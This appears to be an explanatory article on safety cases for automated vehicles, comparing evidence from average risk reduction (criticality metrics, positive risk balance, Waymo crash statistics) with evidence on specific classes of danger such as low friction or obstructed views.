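# Average risk reduction and class-specific evidence in safety cases for automated driving

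## Safety cases and measures of criticality in automated driving

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of automated vehicles write one to justify putting a car with no human driver on public roads. Part of the evidence concerns design rules, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles, and how much danger they remove. Measurements may show that a rule lowers danger on average over all the driving in a data set, but this does not show that it lowers danger on icy roads, or at junctions where a parked van hides a cyclist.

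### Automated driving systems and their domains

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human drives or constantly supervises. At level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. Level 4 needs no such person as long as the vehicle stays within certain conditions, and level 5 has no such restriction. Safety cases are hardest to write for levels 4 and 5 because no driver is there to take over when the system handles a situation badly.

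The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of conditions its developers design it for, including road types, weather and speeds. A robotaxi service might have an ODD of city streets with speed limits up to 60 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. The ODD sets the scope of the safety case. If it excludes snow, the developer must show that the car will not operate in snow, but need not show that it drives well in those conditions.

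### From "no unreasonable risk" to a test result

Engineers usually define safety as freedom from unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fault leads to harm. If a car fails to slow down with a pedestrian in front of it, the failure is a hazardous event, and the pedestrian is injured if nothing averts the collision. The same failure on an empty street hurts nobody. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the system misbehaves, how long it operates where misbehaviour can hurt someone, and how often the hazardous event can still be controlled.

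The word "unreasonable" allows some residual risk. Nolte and colleagues point out that developers cannot foresee every scenario on an open road, and that a car cautious enough to make up for this would be of little use as transport.

A safety case breaks the broad claim of acceptable risk into narrower ones until each is small enough for evidence to bear on it directly. Neurohr (2021), in slides for the German research project VVM (Verification and Validation Methods), drew the structure as claims and sub-claims with arguments and data beneath them. An invented example, much shorter than any real one, could run like this:

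- Claim: within its ODD, the ADS poses no unreasonable risk to its passengers or to other road users.
- Argument: the developers have divided the ODD into scenarios that together cover it, and the risk is acceptable in each.
- Sub-claim: on wet roads, the ADS does not run into a vehicle that brakes ahead of it.
- Argument: the ADS slows down on wet roads, so that it can always stop within the gap.
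- Evidence: in 500 braking tests on a wetted track, the car stopped short of the target every time.

Each step down this list is an inference that can fail even if the test result is true. Water on a test track differs from oil and wet leaves on a city street. The scenarios may not cover the ODD, so Galbas, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper*, treat the argument for coverage as essential to the whole method. Even five hundred successes in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 0.6% per braking manoeuvre, and a car in city traffic brakes many times a day.

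Regulators have begun to ask for such arguments. The UN's first global regulation on fully driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, requires manufacturers to supply structured evidence that there is no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

### Why engineers measure danger instead of waiting for harm

The most direct evidence of safety would be a driving record with few deaths and injuries. Serious harm is so rare per kilometre that no system can build up a long enough record before release. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* estimates 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour on German highways, based on accident statistics for 2014 to 2019 and an assumed mean speed of 100 km/h. That is one death in about 7 million hours, or 700 million kilometres.

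Suppose a developer wanted to show from deaths alone that an ADS is no worse than a human driver. Even if nobody died, the test fleet would need to drive some 2.1 billion kilometres, about three times the distance human drivers cover per death, to support the claim at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would take 24 years. Serious injuries are about sixteen times as frequent as deaths on the same figures, so a test based on them would take a year and a half. But the developer will have changed the software many times by then, and each change raises the question of whether the earlier kilometres still count. If the ADS is in fact worse than a human driver, people will be injured before the test shows it.

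Traffic researchers faced a milder version of this problem long before automated cars, and one remedy was to study traffic conflicts as well as accidents. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) traces the popular form of this approach to 1968, when General Motors promoted it. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a researcher can learn something from observing one junction for a few days. The approach also suits simulation, where developers now do as much of their testing as they can, because they can measure how close a simulated drive came to a collision even when none occurred.

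Researchers use such numbers to try to measure criticality, the combined risk to everyone involved in a traffic situation if it continues. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) add in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* that criticality includes both the probability and the type of harm. They also say that it covers only the time the people involved need to complete what they intend, such as a turn across traffic, and that it tends to rise as fewer ways of avoiding harm remain. A car 20 metres behind a slower one is in a more critical situation if the road is icy and the next lane is full.

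### Metrics for braking and steering

A criticality metric is a function that assigns a traffic scene a number for some aspect of its criticality. To assess a whole drive, or a scenario lasting several seconds, the analyst has to combine the values from successive moments, for instance by taking the worst or the mean. Westhofen and colleagues think it is not yet possible to say in general which way of combining them is best.

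Time to collision (TTC) is the best known of these metrics. For two road users whose predicted positions after a further s seconds are p₁(t + s) and p₂(t + s), it is the smallest s at which the distance between them is zero:

TTC = min { s ≥ 0 : d(p₁(t + s), p₂(t + s)) = 0 }

If no collision is predicted, TTC is infinite. For a car at constant speed v₁ behind a slower one at constant speed v₂, with a gap d, TTC is d / (v₁ − v₂). Analysts commonly treat a situation as critical when TTC falls below a threshold between one and three seconds.

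TTC gives the time left but not whether that time is enough, which depends on what the car can do. Required acceleration comes closer. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the one behind must lose the difference in speed within the gap, and the constant braking this takes is

a_long,req = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d)

Steering has a counterpart. When both vehicles are in line and neither is moving sideways, the car behind must shift by half the sum of the two widths, w₁ and w₂, before it arrives, so that

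a_lat,req = (w₁ + w₂) / TTC²

The brake threat number (BTN) and steer threat number (STN) divide these requirements by what the vehicle has available:

BTN = a_long,req / a_long,available

STN = a_lat,req / a_lat,available

When the BTN is 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, and the same is true of steering when the STN is 1 or more. Both thresholds assume that the vehicles' motion is predicted correctly. The validity of any such metric, meaning how well it tracks real accident risk, is a separate question.

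Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 20 metres behind another that is doing 10 m/s. The required braking is 10² / 40 = 2.5 m/s². If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, the required sideways acceleration is 3.6 / 2² = 0.9 m/s². What is available depends on the friction coefficient μ, the ratio of the greatest force the tyres can pass to the road to the weight pressing them onto it. On a level road, with brakes good enough to use all the grip, the limit is roughly μ times the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The same situation on three surfaces then looks like this:

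| Surface | μ | Available acceleration | TTC | BTN | STN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 2 s | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Slippery road | 0.4 | 3.9 m/s² | 2 s | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 2 s | 1.27 | 0.46 |

On dry asphalt the car needs a third of its braking power. On packed snow it cannot brake in time, though it could still steer around the other car if the next lane were free. The time to collision (TTC) is two seconds in both cases because it does not depend on friction.

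*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) first measures criticality by the larger of the two threat numbers, which would be 1.27 on the snow. This is cautious because the result exceeds 1 as soon as one of the two ways to avoid a collision is no longer available. The paper later leaves the exact combination open pending calibration experiments, and the revised version (Koopmann, Putze and colleagues, 2025) uses BTN alone in its main example.

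They also extend both numbers to a car with no one else around. The required acceleration is then the acceleration needed for the driving task itself, such as staying on the road through a bend. A car that takes a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 15 m/s needs 15² / 100 = 2.25 m/s² of sideways acceleration. That gives an STN of 0.29 on the dry asphalt of the table and 1.15 on the snow, where the car slides off the road.

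### Classes of danger and the rules against them

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues introduced criticality analysis in *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The method aims to reduce the endless variety of traffic to a finite list of factors that account for critical situations. These factors are called criticality phenomena, and examples include an obstructed view and a road user who ignores the right of way. All the scenarios that share a phenomenon form a class of danger. Driving instructors generalize in a similar way when they teach that wet or icy roads are dangerous, why they are, and what to do about it, rather than teaching every slippery bend separately.

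By definition, the factor must be associated with higher criticality but need not cause it. Heavy rain may be associated with hard braking because it makes roads slippery or because it tends to fall when traffic is dense, and the association alone does not show which explanation is correct. To establish the cause, an analyst needs a causal model of how the factor arises and what effects it has.

The running example of Koopmann and colleagues is a reduced coefficient of friction, which they define as μ ≤ 0.4. The class includes snow, black ice and some wet roads, regardless of traffic. The analyst chooses the threshold, so a road with a coefficient of 0.41 lies outside the class, although a car brakes hardly any better there than at 0.39. Other classes also depend on where the threshold is set. In an American meteorological glossary, rain is heavy above 7.6 mm an hour, while the German weather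 service uses 10 mm. A badly chosen threshold can hide an effect in the data, for instance if "heavy" rain includes drizzle.

A class of danger applies to automated vehicles in general, or at least to a broad type of them. For a particular product, engineers use the narrower notion of a triggering condition, a term from ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking down. A triggering condition is a scenario condition that sets off hazardous behaviour by that system. For example, low friction is a class of danger for every car, and a triggering condition might be black ice on a bridge that one manufacturer's sensors mistake for a wet surface, so that the car starts braking too late. According to Neurohr and colleagues, engineers can turn a criticality phenomenon into triggering conditions once they have specified the system and its ODD.

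A safety principle is a general rule or design measure meant to prevent a class of danger or reduce its effect. Prevention often means avoiding the conditions that create the danger. For example, Koopmann and colleagues describe an ADS that does not operate when precipitation reaches 10 mm an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. This rule means the car encounters low friction less often, but it does not make the car safer on the ice it still encounters.

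Slowing down instead reduces the braking the car needs. If the car in the table had approached over the packed snow at 15 m/s instead of 20, the difference in speed would have been 5 m/s, the required braking 0.625 m/s² and the BTN 0.32, the same as on dry asphalt at 20 m/s. The link between the rule and the danger is plain here because the lower speed cuts the required braking to a quarter, just as the snow cuts the available braking to a quarter.

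Other rules do not target a particular class of danger. Koopmann and colleagues consider the rule of always keeping at least 5 metres from other road users. It clearly helps in slow traffic. A car closing at 2 m/s on the one in front must brake at 0.67 m/s² if the gap is 3 metres, but only 0.4 m/s² if it is 5 metres. City driving contains a lot of slow traffic, so the mean BTN over a large set of drives could well fall. But the rule does not change the BTN of 1.27 for the car on packed snow, which was already 20 metres from the one ahead. It also has no effect on the car alone on the snowy bend.

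Koopmann and colleagues conclude that a developer who has adopted such a rule may cite only the average reduction in a safety case, and cannot argue that the rule mitigates slippery roads or any other class of danger. Yet the average reduction is a real result, and it comes from the same metrics that a more specific claim would use. If a rule lowers BTN and STN on average, what may the safety case claim?

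## The case for relying on an average reduction

The measurements show that the car's driving is less dangerous on average with the rule than without it, so the safety case can at least include that claim. Defenders of this kind of evidence consider it the most important claim, because the public bears the total harm from all driving.

### The 5-metre rule as a safety argument

When a car is closing at 2 m/s on the one in front, increasing the gap from 3 to 5 metres cuts the braking needed to avoid a collision by 40%. It also raises the time to collision from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, this cuts the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the car in front by 64%, from 1.6 to 0.58 m/s².

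To find out what this amounts to over all driving, a developer can simulate the same drives with and without the rule. If M_i is the highest BTN in drive i, the reduction in that drive is

D_i = M_i(without rule) − M_i(with rule)

The average reduction over n drives is the mean of these differences, D̄. With s for their standard deviation, its 95% confidence interval is

D̄ ± 1.96 s / √n

Drives that the rule made more dangerous enter the mean with a negative sign. Suppose that over 10,000 drives the mean of the highest BTN falls from 0.310 to 0.290, and that s is 0.2. The average reduction is then 0.020, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.024. On these invented figures, the developer could argue as follows:

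- Claim: within its ODD, the ADS drives with lower average criticality when it keeps at least 5 metres from other road users.
- Argument: BTN and STN track criticality, the simulated drives have the same mix of roads, traffic and weather as the ODD, and the two versions of each drive differ only in the rule.
- Evidence: over 10,000 pairs of drives, the mean highest BTN fell by 0.020 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.024), and the mean highest STN fell as well.

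The developer has to defend the metrics, the simulation and the choice of drives, but does not need to know why any particular drive was dangerous.

### Positive risk balance

The same reasoning applies to harm itself, with crashes and injuries in place of threat numbers. In 2017, the German transport minister's ethics commission concluded that the state should not license automated driving unless it promises less harm overall than human driving. This requirement is now known as a positive risk balance. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission also called for a lower accident risk.

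Neither body explained in detail how a manufacturer should prove this. BMW has developed a framework for doing so, adapted from a procedure in European drug regulation. Drug regulators also have to decide on limited data, and they may approve a medicine with known side effects if its benefits outweigh them.

BMW measures safety performance (SP) as the average distance between collisions of a given severity. If vehicles drive m kilometres in a year and have n such collisions, then

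SP = m / n

and a positive risk balance requires that SP be higher for the ADS than for human drivers. The human figure is hard to pin down. On German motorways, the distance per fatal collision varied between 591 and 782 million kilometres from year to year. BMW's engineers therefore take a five-year average, set the target two standard deviations above it, and recommend a further safety factor for uncertain design assumptions.

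The comparison counts collisions no matter who was at fault, including some outside the system's ODD. For instance, if an ADS never exceeds 130 km/h, human crashes at 180 km/h on the same motorways still belong in the comparison, because the ADS would prevent them by driving more slowly.

During development, the engineers divide the overall target among driving scenarios, setting a limit on crashes per hour from lane changes, for example. They test the ADS against these limits in simulation, on test tracks and later on public roads. Before release they have no crash record for the ADS, and the number of crashes stays small for years afterwards. Suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 cars a year and each drives itself for 5,000 kilometres a year on motorways. At the human level of risk, the whole fleet would have about 280 collisions in five years, 33 of them with injuries.

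BMW therefore estimates the risk balance by simulation before release:

1. Engineers choose a scenario, such as another car cutting in, and draw the speeds, gaps and traffic volumes at random from distributions based on accident or traffic data.
2. They run it many times with a model of a human driver and many times with the ADS, and compare how often each crashes.
3. In longer simulations of ordinary traffic, they compare how often the human model and the ADS get into that scenario in the first place.
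4. They combine the two results and weight each type of conflict by its share of crashes in national statistics.

In symbols, the number of crashes with the ADS relative to the number with human drivers is roughly

R = Σ w_s f_s r_s

Here w_s is the share of today's crashes that come from conflict type s. Relative to a human driver, f_s is how often the ADS meets that conflict, and r_s is its risk of crashing when it does. If a conflict type accounts for 20% of crashes, and the ADS meets it 10% less often and with half the risk, it contributes 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 instead of 0.2. Dangers that the ADS itself creates need a separate term because they do not appear in past crash statistics.

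BMW's engineers tried the method on an illustrative level 3 system for motorways and obtained 31.8% fewer crashes than with human drivers. The risk of a crash fell by 57.3% when another car cut in, but by only 11.5% at motorway entrances. At the end of a traffic jam, or with a pedestrian crossing the road, the ADS did about as well as the human model or slightly worse. The risk rose when the system braked to a standstill in its lane because the driver had not taken over. Other cars also cut in more often, probably because the ADS left larger gaps. The engineers still concluded that they could expect the system to have a positive risk balance, because crashes fell overall.

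After release, the manufacturer checks the estimate against events on the road. The cars record faults and critical situations and report any crash, which the manufacturer investigates. The manufacturer also needs crash data from conventional cars for comparison. Until there are enough crashes to analyse, it has to use critical situations instead, although researchers do not fully know how these relate to crashes.

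### Crash rates on public roads

One robotaxi operator, Waymo, now has enough driverless mileage to compare its actual crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, it had recorded 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash counts come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal regulator. The human benchmark uses police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

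| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals here treat the benchmark as exact and account only for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts. In the most serious category, for example, Waymo had three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark implies.

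The benchmark is also uncertain. About a third of injury crashes in the United States never reach police records, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate, and reporting may differ from city to city.

Robotaxis also drive part of the time with nobody inside to injure, which lowers their injury rate without any improvement in the driving. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of driverless-vehicle crashes above a certain severity injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

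A breakdown by crash type shows where the reduction comes from. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles to January 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, sorted crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest part of the reduction. Those with injuries fell by 96% (interval 87–99%) and those with an airbag deployment by 91% (76–98%). No type showed a statistically significant increase. Waymo's data to June 2026 have the same pattern for injury crashes:

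| Type of injury crash | Expected from human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
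| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

All of these reductions are statistically significant. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, there were also fewer head-on collisions than expected (9 against 13) and fewer crashes following an earlier crash (19 against 30), but these differences could be due to chance.

Waymo supplies the mileage and most of the analysis, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published one in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the operators' crash descriptions and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval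 60–75%). The study still relies on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions that the company wrote, but it makes no assumption about how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

In the same study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. This helps to explain why front-to-rear crashes improved least. Some of the other categories have too few crashes to support a conclusion. For example, the three crashes with cyclists amount to 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Results also differed between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

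Other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. Jang's study instead compares the mix of crash types across all American operators with the mix among human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times. That fits Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But a fleet could have this mix and still crash more often than human drivers, and 79% of the driverless crashes in Jang's comparison were Waymo's.

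### Reasons to judge by the average

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It makes little difference to the public whether those crashes would have happened on wet or dry roads. If the aim is to reduce the number of people hurt, the total reduction in injury crashes is the most direct measure of success.

Jonathan Adkins takes this view. He heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road safety offices. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, he complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while they accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive quotes him as saying that the technology should be judged "by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by a viral video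 or a single incident.

Waiting for more detailed evidence can also lead to more harm. Waymo cites a study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled introducing automated vehicles when they were only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years until they were much safer. RAND found that earlier introduction could prevent more harm. A regulator who demanded separate proof for every class of danger might therefore prolong the harm that human drivers cause. This argument depends on the estimated average being right, since a vehicle that is worse than human drivers does more damage the sooner it is introduced.

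A second advantage is that an average does not require a complete list of dangers. A class-by-class argument has a gap wherever the developer has overlooked a class, but a crash record includes every crash that meets the reporting criteria, whether or not anyone foresaw the cause. Waymo makes the related argument that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars handled many difficult situations badly. The cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. This argument is good for common dangers but weaker for rare ones, which may add too few crashes to the total for anyone to notice.

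General rules can also protect against dangers that the developer never listed or the car fails to recognize. The 5-metre rule works through distance, whatever the state of the road. On packed snow, it lowers the BTN of the car closing at 2 m/s from 0.34 to 0.20, even if the system has misclassified the snow as wet asphalt. It would also help with undetected oil spills or worn tyres. A rule to slow down on ice works only if the car detects the ice or has other evidence that ice is likely.

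The remaining argument is statistical: dividing crashes into smaller groups makes the estimate for each group less certain. With n crashes, the 95% margin of error from chance alone is roughly 1.96/√n of the crash rate. Waymo's 180 or so injury crashes give a margin of about 15%. If an analyst divided them equally among ten groups, the margin in each would be about 46%. Waymo gives this loss of precision as a reason for combining all its software versions in one comparison. It adds that researchers studying automatic emergency braking often combine data from several manufacturers for an overall estimate.

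Large effects become clear early in pooled data. According to Jang, Waymo's researchers had found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% in the latest figures. Deaths are still too rare to compare separately, even in the pooled data, so Waymo counts them together with serious injuries.

### What claim the evidence establishes

The crash data support the claim that, on ordinary streets in five urban areas up to June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had about 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than the benchmark for human drivers. The comparison covers the whole vehicle and the service that operates it, from the sensors to the choice of routes, so it does not show how much any one design rule contributed.

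The claim also applies only to the mix of driving in the data. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its record and the benchmark cannot be used to compare the cars with human drivers on snow. The breakdown by crash type does not help, because "intersection" identifies where vehicles collided but not whether the road was slippery or a parked van blocked the view. Teoh and colleagues did record road conditions, and two of the 64 crashes they studied happened on wet roads. They could not calculate a crash rate for wet roads because nobody had published how many miles the cars or the human drivers had covered on them.

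Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers is a choice, and the benchmark includes people who were drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo agrees, and uses its safety case to decide, before release, whether a new version is safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

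The invented figures for the 5-metre rule support only the claim that it lowers the mean highest BTN by 0.020 over the simulated mix of drives. To claim fewer injuries, a developer would also have to show that a lower BTN in those drives means fewer or milder crashes.

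## The case for evidence on each class of danger

Evidence that a rule lowers average danger, and even that it prevents injuries, does not show whether the rule lowers danger on ice. An assessor can fairly ask about ice because each person faces a specific danger, not the average. A robotaxi's good record on dry streets does not protect a cyclist in front of it on an icy one.

### Three objections to the 5-metre rule

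Koopmann and colleagues raised three objections to the 5-metre rule in 2022. One is that nobody can be sure the rule will help in other situations where the danger has the same cause. Their example is a car that swerves on an icy road with no other traffic. Like the car alone on the snowy bend, it has nobody to keep a distance from, so no minimum gap could lower its steer threat number (STN). Driving more slowly would lower it, and staying off icy roads would avoid the problem.

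Another objection is that an average risk reduction cannot support a safety case's sub-claim about slippery roads. Most of the drives included in the average take place on roads with good grip, so the average could be much the same whether or not the rule helped on slippery ones.

Koopmann and colleagues also object that untargeted rules make a car drive inefficiently where there is no danger, for instance by keeping its distance from parked vehicles. A car that had to stay 5 metres from every parked car could not drive down a narrow street with cars parked on both sides, so the developer would have to add exceptions and justify each one. Larger gaps can also have side effects, such as the extra cut-ins in BMW's motorway simulations.

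Inefficiency is a drawback rather than a danger, and rules aimed at a class have drawbacks too. A service that stops whenever heavy precipitation coincides with frost leaves its passengers without a ride. The objection about the safety case matters more, but Koopmann and colleagues overstate it. They reason that if nobody designed a rule for a class of danger, nobody can argue that it works there. Yet a developer could simulate the 5-metre rule on slippery roads alone and report how far it lowers the brake threat number (BTN) in those drives. The result would be evidence about slippery roads, even if the developer didn't write the rule with them in mind. The rule would help the car that closes at 2 m/s on packed snow, though not the car alone in the bend. The safety case lacks a measurement within the class, which a developer can try to supply for any rule.

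Koopmann and colleagues softened their stance on statistics between the two versions of the paper. In the 2022 abstract they warn that methods based on association may lead to spurious conclusions, but in the 2025 abstract they object only to relying on such methods alone. In both versions they promise safety principles that "provably reduce" the criticality linked to a particular factor.

### How engineers find the classes and test them

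Evidence on each class requires a list of classes. Criticality analysis, the method for reducing traffic to a finite list of dangerous factors, is meant to produce one. In their 2023 project report, Neurohr and colleagues describe a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts collect candidate factors from brainstorming sessions, accident databases, videos of critical scenes and driving-school catalogues.
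2. They describe each factor in a fixed vocabulary and then define it formally, so that a program can search for it in recorded traffic.
3. They choose a criticality metric that should respond to the factor and test whether the two go together. If the association is too weak, they redefine the factor more broadly or more narrowly, or drop it.
4. They check whether an existing explanation already covers the factor, as an explanation of low friction might cover black ice. If not, they build a causal model.
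5. They use the model to derive safety principles.

Defining the factors formally takes more work than one might expect. One factor on the list is a cyclist riding over a pedestrian crossing where this is not allowed. Before a program can find such a scene, someone has to define a cyclist, a crossing and improper use, and state how they relate in space and time. Westhofen and colleagues did this for a set of factors and used a logic program to search for them in drone recordings of German intersections.

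Babisch and colleagues, whose results the project report summarizes, worked with accidents instead. They started with 166 candidate factors and searched for them in GIDAS, a German database of reconstructed accidents. Among 15,417 urban accidents involving a passenger car, they found 116 of the candidates. They then estimated how many accidents per billion kilometres of driving involve each factor. For three of them, the figures were:

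| Factor | Accidents with any injury | With serious injury or death | With death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users' planned paths cross | 455 | 70.3 | 1.4 |
| Obstructed view | 189 | 32.6 | 0.4 |
| Another road user ignores the right of way | 168 | 30.2 | 0.9 |

Low friction came sixth in the ranking, with 203 injury accidents per billion kilometres.

The calculation rests on Bayes' theorem. Let F stand for the presence of the factor, A for an accident and S for a given severity. The risk that goes with the factor is then

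P(F) · P(A | F) · P(S | A, F) = P(F | A) · P(A) · P(S | A, F)

The left side requires the share of all driving that takes place with the factor present, which accident records do not contain. The right side requires only the overall accident rate and the share of accidents in which the factor was present. For example, the overall rate was about 826 injury accidents per billion kilometres. An obstructed view was present in 22.9% of these accidents, and 17.2% of the accidents with an obstructed view caused serious injury or death. Multiplying these numbers gives about 33 accidents per billion kilometres that involved an obstructed view and caused serious injury or death.

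Because of this shortcut, the result cannot show that a factor makes driving more dangerous. Low friction was present in about a quarter of the accidents. If a quarter of urban driving took place on slippery roads, we would expect that share even if low friction were harmless. If only a tenth did, the accident rate on slippery roads would be three times the rate elsewhere. Hard braking ranks highest, with 476 accidents per billion kilometres, but drivers often brake hard because they are already in danger. Neurohr and colleagues count these figures as a test of association, but the figures are more useful for deciding which factors to study first.

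Accident records of human drivers also cannot reveal dangers that only machines face. Low sun may overexpose a camera, or an algorithm may misclassify an object that was missing from its training data. The project therefore planned a separate search for factors that arise from sensors. Engineers begin by imagining a flawless sensor, such as a camera with unlimited resolution but a fixed field of view, and work out what it would still miss. They can do this before anyone has built the car. To learn what errors real sensors make, they have to observe a particular product and generalize.

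### Claims about a single class

With a defined class, a developer can make two claims that an overall average does not support. One is that the car meets the danger less often, and the other is that the danger has less effect when the car does meet it. For slippery roads, an invented safety case might include the following:

- Claim: within the ODD, low friction poses no unreasonable risk.
- Argument: the service stops when ice is likely, and the ADS slows down on any slippery road it still encounters.
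- Evidence on frequency: over one winter, the share of driving on roads with μ ≤ 0.4 fell from 3% to 0.5%.
- Evidence on effect: in 2,000 pairs of simulated drives on such roads, the mean highest BTN fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

Each piece of evidence can fail separately. If the weather forecast misses a frost, the first rule does not work, but the second may still work. If the car cannot detect ice, only the first rule helps.

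The developer can also compare the ADS with human drivers within the class. Neurohr and colleagues suggest using the accident figures for each factor as the human benchmark. For instance, the ADS would need a positive risk balance for obstructed views as well as overall. On the GIDAS figures, this would mean fewer than 32.6 accidents with serious injury or death per billion kilometres in which an obstructed view was present.

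Waymo has already used a restriction of this kind. In a 2026 recall notice, NHTSA reports that the company's cars might slow down for standing water on higher-speed roads and then drive into it. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Those measures reduce how often the cars encounter flooded roads, but they do not make the cars better at recognizing them.

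Criticality analysis takes place before any particular vehicle is designed, as Neurohr and colleagues explained when they introduced it, so several manufacturers can use the same list of classes. The list does not show how well a given car handles each class, so every manufacturer still needs its own tests. The German project did not get as far as testing rules. Neurohr and colleagues report that their work on safety principles remained theoretical because they lacked the resources to carry it out.

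### Koopman and Widen's argument against net risk

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University (not Tjark Koopmann, the lead author of the causality paper), and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have a different reason to look beyond the average. They argue that net risk, the total harm after gains are set against losses, is not a sufficient test of safety even if it is known exactly. Their position, as summarized in an interview in Autonomous Vehicle International, is that developers must supplement a positive risk balance with other considerations, including risk transfer, negligent driving and "unreasonable fine-grain risk".

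Risk transfer means that some people become safer at the expense of others. Suppose 100 people a year die in a city's traffic, 70 in cars and 30 on foot. Automated vehicles then cut deaths in cars to 35 but raise deaths on foot to 45. Total deaths fall by a fifth, but walking becomes 50% more dangerous, and many pedestrians never chose to use the new technology. Children, old people and wheelchair users may be especially exposed if the system is worse at detecting them or predicting their movements.

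Under negligence law, a driver who runs a red light and hits someone cannot escape liability by pointing to twenty years of careful driving. Koopman and Widen want to hold a computer driver to the same standard, so that a good average safety record does not excuse conduct that would count as negligent in a person.

Fine-grain risk is harm concentrated in one place or one kind of situation. A fleet might be much safer than human drivers across a city but repeatedly endanger people at one badly mapped junction. The city-wide risk figure would hardly change, but residents near the junction would have good reason to complain.

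Waymo's record gives no sign that risk has shifted to people outside cars. Its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are at least as far below the human benchmark as its injury crashes overall. The harder problem for Koopman and Widen is how finely to divide the groups, because any fleet will do worse than human drivers in some groups if they are small enough, if only by chance. Their argument therefore needs a judgement about which groups deserve separate protection and how much extra risk is unreasonable.

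### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Children getting on or off a school bus are one such group. American traffic laws generally require drivers to stop when the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and to wait until the arm retracts. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought other such incidents were likely.

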